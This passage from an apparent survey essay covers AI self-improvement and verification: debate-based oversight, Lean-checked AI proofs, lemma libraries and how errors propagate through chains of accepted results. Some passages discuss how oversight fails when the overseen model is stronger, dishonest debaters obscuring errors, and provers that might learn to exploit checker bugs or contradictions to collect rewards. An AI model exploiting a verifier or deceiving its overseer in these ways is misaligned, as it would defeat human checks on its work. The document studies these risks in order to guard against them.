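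In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what may be the most serious objection to debate. A dishonest debater can give a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side knows which one is wrong, so the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave a partial answer. In their method, one model breaks a claim into parts, and the other assigns each part a probability. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities. Long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold may well fail that condition.

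Experiments moderately support debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged contested factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one, though those who began as sceptics gained less.

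In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They measured capability with a chess-style rating. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in the deception game Mafia and 10% in a task of spotting hidden backdoors in code. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. Debate between present models has no guarantee like that of an interactive proof, which holds however strong the prover is.

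### From formal verifiers to a model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is stronger with stronger evaluators. Kinds of evaluators differ in what they guarantee, and the guarantee generally weakens as the range of questions widens.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | The conclusion follows from the stated axioms and definitions | Mathematics and exactly specified software | A statement that isn't the intended one, or a bug in the checker |
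| Test suite | The program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Most software | Untested inputs, and programs fitted to the tests |
| Experiment | A prediction held under the conditions tried, within a margin of error | Claims about the physical world | Noise, hidden causes, cost and delay |
| Learned judge | The judge scored the candidate highly | Almost anything a model can read | Confident mistakes, and candidates that exploit the judge's preferences |
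| The model's own confidence | The model finds its answer plausible | Anything the model can answer | Errors the model cannot see in its own work |

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales wanted one for his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, because referees had spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. A formal version, finished in 2014, removed the remaining doubt.

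Tests give a statistical guarantee at best. If a program passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This guarantee doesn't hold if the generator had access to the tests, or if users supply different kinds of inputs.

Experiments are hard to place in a single order. An engineer can prove that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations, but only measurement can establish that the equations describe how steel behaves.

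The model's review of its own work, at the bottom of the table, adds little. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that without external feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study in which nine models translated literary texts, and revision improved fluency and style more reliably than faithfulness to the original. A model can judge its own work somewhat better when it has explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

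Some practical decisions could become easier to check. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI system returns an answer together with a machine-checkable proof that the answer follows from published rules. Its working examples include computing a tax bill and checking whether an autonomous vehicle complies with regulations. The person relying on the answer needs only a proof checker, even if the system that produced the answer is opaque. But the scheme doesn't cover free-form prose, and it doesn't establish that the inputs are genuine or that the published rules are right.

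### Proofs that no person had found

Until recently, most machine-checked proofs were of theorems people had already proved. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs for open problems, and a simple checker could confirm those proofs.

In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial in variables that are each 0 or 1 always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies appreciably, then some single variable must have a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run,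 and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof, although he had not yet understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through the argument. He added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He had posed the problem but could not solve it or, at first, follow the solution, and he still had good grounds to accept it.

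On November 24, OpenAI released a result on the Fourier transform, whose standard algorithm is one of the most widely used in computing. Since 1965 that algorithm has taken on the order of N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the model of computation in which OpenAI settled the question. Each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available, with any constants as weights. The minimum number of steps is about N times the square root of log N. The proof checker Lean verified that this many steps are both sufficient and necessary.

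Within a day, an outside blogger rebuilt the formal proof on a personal computer in about four hours. As a test, he changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the comparison tool correctly rejected the altered version. The result will change little in practice, because it could save at most a factor of four or five for a million samples, and the model doesn't account for data movement.

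In the most famous case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the exported proof. One checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*,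 2026).

A few minutes of mechanical checking confirmed the product of months of work. Checkers can have bugs too, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, wrote one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Ordinary review handles long arguments much less well than mechanical checking does. Torres notes that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

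These systems surpassed their builders to different degrees. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, so the Riemann proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from a run of a few days and is better evidence of what a system can do with less guidance. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, most from a single prompt. All of these cases are in mathematics.

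The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human understood the proof or could take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The certification that followed resolves the doubt over correctness about as well as anyone can for a long proof, but it doesn't address the lack of human understanding. A self-improving system can build on a theorem that no person understands, but people who want to direct the system would then know less about what it is building.

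### Whether the statement is the intended one

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might formalise Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the claim. Lean would never accept a proof of this false statement. A more dangerous mistake is to state a theorem whose conditions nothing can satisfy, because the theorem is then trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

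The Riemann hypothesis was safe in this respect, because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it carefully. Statements in newer or more elaborate subjects are harder to check. The company Axiom Math published a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups in October, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in such an intricate list would probably have made the statement false.

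Lean code can also prove less than readers assume. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. In a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), it had warned that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

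Checking statements may take more work as a system accumulates its own results, because any concepts it introduces come with definitions that nobody has yet examined.

### Where self-improvement loops exist

If checking is the limiting factor, self-improving systems should be common where checking is easy and rare elsewhere. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, a report on a system called MetaRSI. They counted systems that read evidence of their own performance, modify their own data, weights or surrounding software, and continue from the modified version, with a result reported on a named benchmark. They found 55 such systems across 22 domains.

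They then placed each domain on a five-step ladder according to how its practical benchmark is scored:

1. Running tests or matching exact answers.
2. Simulation.
3. Reproducing a reported result.
4. Carrying out a procedure with a laboratory instrument.
5. Expert assessment against a rubric, with no established right answer.

Higher steps had fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. All but two of the 55 loops were on the first three steps. The other two were in robotic manipulation and in law, for the narrow task of classifying criminal charges. Eight domains had no loops. None of the 33 loops that Tan and colleagues added to the count in August 2026 came from the top two steps.

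Lack of capability doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Models score between 67.8 and 80.8 on factual questions in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, similar to their scores in domains with many loops. Robotic manipulation has a loop despite a score of 12.8. In the 17 domains with a capability score, the correlation between the ladder and the number of loops was still −0.67 after controlling for capability. After controlling for the ladder, the correlation between capability and the number of loops fell to 0.45 and was not statistically significant.

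This evidence is weaker than it looks. Tan and colleagues assigned the steps themselves. With 17 domains, the margin of error around 0.45 runs from about zero to nearly 0.8, so capability could matter a great deal. Their capability scores come from recall questions, on which models do 35 to 83 points better than on practical tasks in the same fields. Requiring a benchmark result probably also favours subjects that are easy to score, which builds some of the correlation into the method. Researchers may have built loops in the easiest fields first, so the count cannot establish that a loop in law or history would fail. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if ease of checking determines where such systems appear first.

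### Judgments without an agreed check

A research programme also depends on judgments that have no agreed check, such as which problem to work on. The results of a choice may take years to arrive, and nobody sees what the rejected problems would have yielded. Chen and colleagues divide this bottleneck into verification, which better evaluators could improve, and the earlier step of choosing what deserves evaluation. Their ordering of verifiers doesn't apply to that earlier step.

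*SoundnessBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure one judgment of this general kind, whether a model can tell a well-designed study from a badly designed one before seeing the results. It contains 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The model must decide whether each proposal's planned experiments could adequately test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the proposal is novel or the hypothesis turned out to be true. The benchmark labels 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, so a model that approved everything would be right 58% of the time.

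The labels come from conference reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so some of their criticisms may concern things that a proposal doesn't reveal. To offset this, experts assessed a subset of the proposals without seeing the results. The unsound group averages 1.77 on the reviewers' scale and the sound group 3.22, so the benchmark leaves out most of the borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge.

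A high score on such a benchmark would mean that a model agrees with expert reviewers, which could make it useful for discarding bad ideas with little effort. The score could not show that the model judges better than the reviewers, because a model with better judgment would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. In factoring or formal proof, by contrast, a weak verifier can confirm an answer that it could not have produced.

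## How accepted results make later ones cheaper

Storing a proved theorem in a library can greatly reduce the work that the next proof takes. It doesn't expand what the system can prove in principle, because the theorem already followed from the axioms. But a system with limited time may reach results that it would otherwise never reach.

Suppose a property P holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number x it also holds for x + 1. Proving P(2^20) one step at a time takes 1,048,576 applications of this rule. A system that stores lemmas can first apply the rule twice to prove that P(x) implies P(x + 2) for every x. Applying that lemma twice proves that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and so on. The twentieth lemma is that P(x) implies P(x + 2^20), and applying it to P(0) proves P(2^20). The twenty lemmas take two applications each and the final step takes one, so the whole proof takes 41.

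Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014) explain in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* that every proof of P(2^n) without lemmas has to apply the rule 2^n times, but the proof's length grows only in proportion to n when lemmas are used. They compare the difference to writing a number in binary instead of tally marks.

The lemmas save so much because they hold for every x and the proof uses each of them twice. Storing particular facts such as P(1), P(2) and P(3) would not shorten the proof. Faster hardware is also a poor substitute for lemmas. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to mathematics that definitions and lemmas can compress. In the example, a billionfold increase in speed helps only as much as about thirty more lemmas.

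### Cut elimination and Gödel's speed-up theorem

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that every cut can be removed from a proof in standard first-order logic without changing the theorem it proves. Removing a cut means copying the lemma's proof into every place that uses the lemma, so the copies multiply when lemmas depend on other lemmas.

The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 objects cannot fit into n boxes with one object per box, has proofs whose length grows as a fixed power of n. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, an introduction to cut elimination, notes that without cuts the length must grow exponentially. The gap can be far larger in logic with "for all" and "there exists". Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found theorems that have proofs of length about n, but whose shortest cut-free proofs have length roughly 2^2^2…, a tower of n twos.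 A tower of five twos has almost 20,000 digits.

In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos describes an inference that has a proof a few pages long. A cut-free proof, which does without lemmas, would be too long to fit in the physical universe. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) concludes from this example that lemmas are dispensable only in principle.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that lemmas save nearly as much in ordinary mathematics. They also don't explain how to find a good lemma. In a cut-free proof, every formula is essentially a piece of the statement to be proved, which narrows the search, whereas a lemma can be any formula. Hetzl and colleagues give this as the reason automated provers have typically worked without lemmas. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues studied a different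 example, from Boolos's 1987 paper *A Curious Inference*, which has a short proof in higher-order logic, where general statements can be about properties as well as objects. Automated provers found a short proof and its lemmas, but only after people had supplied suitable shorthand notation.

Gödel's speed-up theorem, from 1936, shows that adding axioms can make some proofs much shorter. One example is the statement "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols", where Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The statement is true if those axioms are consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove it, but only by something like checking every shorter string of symbols to confirm that none is a proof. With the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the proof takes a few lines. More generally, a stronger system can shorten some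 proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance.

A system that accumulates theorems under fixed axioms doesn't get this second kind of saving, because it never adds an axiom. Some statements have no proof of any length from those axioms, however many lemmas the system accumulates. The theorem gives no reason to believe the new axiom.

### How much lemmas save in existing mathematics

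*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Mathlib compresses mathematics by replacing every reference in its entries with the full content until only primitive symbols remained. The longest entry expanded to about 10^104 symbols. Expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions and lemmas, while the length of what people wrote stayed about the same.

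They argue that this is a special feature of the mathematics people care about. A counting argument shows that most long strings can't be compressed this way. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand zeros and ones. With a library of about a million (2^20) stored pieces, sequences of s pieces can spell at most 2^(20s) different strings, so some strings need at least 50 pieces. The library therefore shortens the hardest strings by a factor of at most 20, whereas twenty lemmas shortened the proof of P(2^20) more than 25,000-fold. A growing library will help much less in a subject with little repeated structure.

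Reusing results within a single proof usually shortens it only slightly. Aryal measured about 143,000 Mathlib proofs and found that 74% of their cuts were used only once, which makes a proof easier to follow but no shorter. Sharing repeated parts could halve the size of only 2.1% of the proofs. This measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses the reuse that shortens the doubling example, where a general lemma is applied to different values.

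Aryal also found that AI systems organise their proofs less efficiently than people do. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the compression available from naming repeated parts, against 31% for a sample of OpenAI's. Some of this gap comes from automated tools that write long repetitive passages, but for proofs without such tools the figures are still 86% and 55%. OpenAI's proofs also introduce many intermediate claims that don't shorten them. The proofs are still correct, and a reward for correctness alone does not favour reusable ones.

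### Whether provers reuse what they store

A lemma pool can serve a single problem, as Seed-Prover's does, or persist across many. Splitting up a problem is useful by itself. *LEAP* (2026), a system that sketches a proof and then proves the parts with feedback from Lean, raised the success rate of general models on a set of olympiad problems from under 10% to 70%. But for gains to compound over the long run, results from one problem must help with others.

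Early attempts with language models mostly failed at this. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas for the proof checker Isabelle, and TroVE, which stores Python functions. LEGO-Prover very rarely reused its lemmas, and never reused the same one twice. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) then examined LEGO-Prover more closely. Of 189 successful proofs by one model, 13 contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared that way in the proofs of two different problems. The paper also found no sign that the system adapted lemmas for reuse.

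LEGO-Prover looked better than a simpler prover because the comparison gave both the same number of attempts, even though each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler prover 23.1% at equal attempts. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler prover 23.1%, a difference within the noise.

Xujie Si, one of the three critics, later co-authored *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that does reuse its lemmas. It alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, it attempts training problems with its current library and breaks the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar theorems, looks for a more general lemma behind each group, proves that lemma in Lean and removes near-duplicates. It keeps each library below 100 lemmas by dropping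 the least used ones when the library is full. On average across three subjects, 58% of the lemmas helped with new problems, and 71% of the theorems the system proved used at least one library lemma.

Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered on 154 inequality problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated wake and sleep stages | 76 |
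| One pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Retrieval in the style of LEGO-Prover | 61 |

A library of ungrouped, overly specific lemmas worked no better than having no library. The critics were apparently right about the systems they studied, but the problem was what those systems stored, and a library of general lemmas can work. DreamProver also used about half as many tokens per test problem as a comparable system without a persistent library. This figure doesn't seem to include the tokens used to build the library, which saves tokens overall only if it is used on enough later problems.

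*ProofEvolve* (2026) generalizes a result proved within one problem by making the local assumptions explicit and letting the variables range freely. Lean checks the general theorem before the system stores it. On artificial problems built so that later ones depend on earlier ones, the system solved 19.8% with a growing library and 7.3% when the experimenters emptied the library before each problem.

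In its more informative test, on real competition-style theorems, a model first built a library of 5,546 of its own checked proofs, then tried to prove 744 new theorems with eight relevant entries in its prompt. It solved 53.4%, against 49.5% with no entries and 49.6% with eight random ones, so the gain came from the entries' relevance rather than the extra text. But the first 1,000 proofs already gave a gain of 3.3 percentage points, and the full library raised it only to 3.9, so adding separate proofs evidently has diminishing returns. The test is weaker evidence about libraries in which lemmas build on one another, as in the doubling example, and DreamProver's improvement from repeated stages suggests that building in layers matters.

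### Program libraries and agent skills

Stored programs, like lemmas, can be combined. DreamCoder, a 2021 system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, built increasingly complex functions for tasks such as editing text and drawing. *VeriBase* (2026) stores code with theorems about what the code does. Its library gained a function for finding the largest number in a list, and two theorems about that function, from a programming problem about the occupancy of a waiting room. The solution to a later problem about covering intervals reused all three. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on that later problem without the library and finished in 213 seconds with it. Of 661 successful runs, 173 explicitly cited stored theorems and 117 cited stored code.

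Agents that browse the web or edit spreadsheets keep skills, which are usually written instructions paired with code. Chen and colleagues trace the practice to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft. No checker like Lean guarantees that a skill is good, and the evidence is more mixed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, but skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. In *SkillAxe* (2026), by contrast, an Excel assistant's success rate rose from 16% to 52% with 69 model-written skills. Those skills came from training tasks, which may explain the difference.

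Testing skills before storing them seems to help. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system whose success rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the model that vetted new skills.

Finding the right skill is also hard. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared skills retrieved by keyword with irrelevant skills of the same length, and the retrieved ones never did better. Giving the agent exactly the skill it needed helped decisively only when the agent lacked the knowledge that skill contained. According to *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the benefit shrinks when agents have to search a large collection. Even so, searching for skills and then refining them raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a general test of computer tasks from 57.7% to 65.5%.

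### When a result becomes a new check

Accepted lemmas shorten later derivations, and relevant examples make those derivations easier to find. An accepted result can also provide a faster way to check later results.

The Lucas–Lehmer test for numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is an odd prime, is a simple example. The test starts with 4. Each round squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by 2^p − 1. If the remainder is zero after p − 2 rounds, 2^p − 1 is prime. For p = 5, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. For 2^127 − 1, the test takes 125 rounds, whereas trying every possible divisor could take about 10^19 divisions. Édouard Lucas used an early version of this test in 1876 to show that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, 27 years before Cole presented its factors.

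The test has no obvious connection with divisors, so nobody would trust it without a proof. Mathlib contains a proof that it never passes a composite number. Once Lean has accepted that theorem, it can establish that a particular number is prime by carrying out the test's rounds. The theorem makes the calculation a sound verifier, and the guarantee comes from Lean, the older verifier that checked the theorem.

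The same method works for a decision procedure, a program that settles every question of some kind. Someone writes the program, proves once that its "yes" answers are always right, and then only has to run it. Alternatively, the program can write a separate proof, or certificate, for each answer. Lean's arithmetic procedure omega does this, so a bug in omega cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. But certificates can be large. Aryal found that the certificates of such automated tools make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% of those in Mathlib.

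Proving a procedure correct saves time only if the system uses the procedure often enough. Suppose a certificate takes a seconds to check, running the verified procedure takes b seconds, and the proof took C seconds. The proof then saves time overall after C/(a − b) uses. With a = 10, b = 1 and a proof that took 25 hours, that is 10,000 uses. A system that checks millions of candidates would pass that number quickly and could then check more candidates in the same amount of time.

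Running the procedure as compiled machine code is faster still, but the result then also depends on the compiler being correct. Lean's command for this, native_decide, therefore adds an axiom. *ProofEvolve* rejects proofs that use native_decide because they would weaken the guarantee that makes the library safe to build on.

Hardware verification can also avoid repeated checks. The usual method, model checking, examines each circuit design separately. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead proves theorems in which the width of the circuit is a variable, so a single proof covers every width. For adders built from blocks that pass a carry along, one stored theorem extends the correctness of each block to the whole adder, much as the doubling lemmas extend a single step. The system proved all 63 test tasks, while an ordinary agent proved 92.1% of them and needed twice as many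 rounds on average. Stored proof knowledge shortened proofs by 16.3% and cut verification time by 23.2%.

Adding an automatic procedure sometimes helps more than adding lemmas. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a prover that started each problem with an empty library. It proved the same bookkeeping fact about writing to an array in more than fifty runs, using effort that could determine whether it finished the hardest problems. The paper recommends stronger automation more than a special lemma library. An automatic procedure can settle a whole class of such facts without the prover having to find the right lemma for each one.

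### What a large library costs

New lemmas can make proofs shorter but harder to find. Suppose a prover searches blindly, choosing from 100 stored results at each of 10 steps. It faces 100^10, or 10^20, possible sequences. If adding ten lemmas shortens the proof to 8 steps, the number of sequences falls to about 2 × 10^16. If the same shortening takes 900 new lemmas, the number rises to 10^24. Real provers don't search blindly, but the calculation shows why retrieval has to improve as the library grows.

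Duplicates give a system more to search through without shortening later work. The Excel assistant did just as well with 22 consolidated skills as with its original 69. Mathlib's human reviewers similarly keep duplicates out of its library of mathematics. *MathlibLemma* (2026) produced machine-checked proofs of 1,506 simple facts that mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib lacked. It treats them only as candidates for Mathlib, because someone still has to decide whether each is redundant, general enough and easy to maintain.

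Libraries can also keep a search close to familiar problems. Retrieval by similarity favours results that resemble the current goal, and DreamProver discards the lemmas that past problems used least. Both rules suit more problems of the same kind, but they could miss or delete a lemma that a new subject needs. *ProofEvolve* partly reduces this risk by keeping structurally different proofs of a problem even when one of them scores best. Aksenov and colleagues propose steering AI provers towards the compressible regions where human mathematics is found, which would make a library more useful but could also lead a system away from subjects that need new concepts. DreamProver's tests would probably not reveal such a loss, because DreamProver learned a separate library for each subject and used it on problems from the same subject.

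## How errors pass along a chain of accepted results

A library saves work because many later results depend on the same few lemmas. For the same reason, one false lemma can undermine a large part of the library. In the doubling example, a mistake in the first lemma would invalidate the proofs of the nineteen lemmas built on it.

Long chains therefore need very reliable steps. If a result depends on 100 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong despite passing the verifier, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 0.01% chance of error per step, it is about 99%. At that same error rate, the chance that all 29,511 theorems used in the Fermat proof are right would be only about 5%. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in three million. The steps added last may also be the least reliable, since the contamination formula implies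 that the share of new entries that are wrong rises as good results become scarce.

In logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If an error leaves a library containing both a theorem and its negation, a prover can use the two to prove anything, including statements unrelated to the error. A prover rewarded for each accepted proof would then be able to earn every reward with a short proof from the contradiction, and training would reinforce this.

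A sign error led OpenAI to retract three papers from its October release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. If an error went unnoticed for years, far more papers could depend on it.

### Errors that repeated checks miss

Repeating a check helps only with mistakes that the verifier sometimes catches. Suppose a verifier misses each mistake of a recognisable kind 10% of the time, at random, and a share s of all mistakes are of a kind it never recognises. After k checks, the chance that a mistake survives is

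s + (1 − s) × 0.1^k.

With s = 1%, about 11% of mistakes survive one check, 2% survive two, and 1.1% survive three. Further checks cannot bring the figure below 1%.

The share of mistakes that pass however often the verifier checks, the floor, rises when the same model writes the candidates and checks them. The model can correct the mistakes it recognises before it submits anything. If it cannot recognise 1% of its mistakes and removes 90% of the rest, the unrecognisable share of those that reach the verifier rises to about 9%. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* warns that when one model family supplies both the proposals and the judgments, a rising score may reflect growing agreement within the system instead of growing competence.

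Shared causes also make errors cluster. If a single misconception caused every error, a 100-step chain with a 1% error rate per step could be entirely right 99% of the time, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. But when the misconception did occur, every step would be wrong, and a verifier that shared it would not catch the errors.

### How a small kernel contains errors

Lean accepts a proof only after a small component called the kernel has checked it. The language model, search procedure and automated tools that helped write the proof can all be faulty, because the kernel checks what they produce. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the early attempts in which the agents lost track of the project. Nobody had to decide how far to trust those agents, because the kernel checked their work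 like everything else.

A kernel also keeps the chance of error from compounding with each step, because one program applies the same rules to every step. If that program is correct, a proof with a million steps is as sound as a proof with ten. If it has a bug, the bug matters only if some proof relies on it. This is more likely to happen by accident as the library grows, and a generator trained on the kernel's verdicts might learn to exploit the bug systematically.

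Independent re-checking reduces this risk. Each Lean proof names the results it uses, so software can trace a theorem back to the axioms and export the whole proof to a different checker. Rerunning the same kernel would repeat its bugs, but a checker that other people wrote separately probably has different ones.

Developers needed these precautions in 2026. Breitner recalls that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, until AI models became good at finding them. A short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, its external checkers and other proof assistants. Lean's developers made its logic easier to implement and encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection now holds 36. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, except when someone asked it to, although some people feared that agents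 would.

### Two very large formal proofs

The two largest proofs of 2026 whose mathematics people had already published are a good test of these methods.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 43.1 million |
| Contents | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas | 2.05 million declarations |
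| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| Problems in the published argument | None of note | 34 noteworthy deviations |

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent planned a proof around the claim that all the functions in a certain family had coefficients with bounded denominators, but dropped the plan when another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. These informal reviews mainly saved effort, because Lean's kernel would never have accepted a proof of a false statement.

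Two external checkers accepted the finished proof. Buzzard also compiled it himself and ran a tool that confirmed the result. On a machine with 96 cores, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formal proof by other people covers the smaller odd primes. Human proofs often go wrong where they join arguments from different sources, but Lean checks the join as strictly as any other step. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he thinks the project taught mathematicians essentially nothing about it.

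The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test, because its human proof had more room for error. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) recounts that they announced the proof as complete in 1983, but that it still had a gap, which a 1,221-page paper closed in 2004.

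Axiom's engineers and mathematicians gave their agents an initial plan with 108 milestones. The final version draws on 715 papers and books, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Most of the errors the work exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. However, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve.

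The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes it as a technical result that helps show that the list of simple groups is complete. Its 1986 proof depends on an assertion that turned out to be false. According to Huxiu, the assertion fails for PSL₂(49), a group built from two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Axiom then worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, whose earlier work was the basis for a new theorem that closes the gap.

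A key step in the classification had rested on a faulty proof for 40 years, yet both the step and the classification are true. Calculating how errors build up along a chain gives the probability that the derivation is sound, but a conclusion can be true even if its derivation is flawed. Mathematicians also had other reasons to believe the classification, including decades of work with finite groups that turned up no exception. A system that accepts results only because of their derivations, and checks those derivations with a weak verifier, would have no such independent evidence.

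The case also bears on an old objection to formal proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem earns belief when people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. It lists regress among the fatal flaws of automated proof, because a checker is itself a program that someone has to check. In practice the regress can stop at a few small programs that different people have written and examined. The social process of reading and criticism has no firmer stopping point, and it missed the false assertion of 1986. But it arrived at the right theorem, and it gave people an understanding of the subject that 43 million lines of Lean do not provide.

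### What remains trusted

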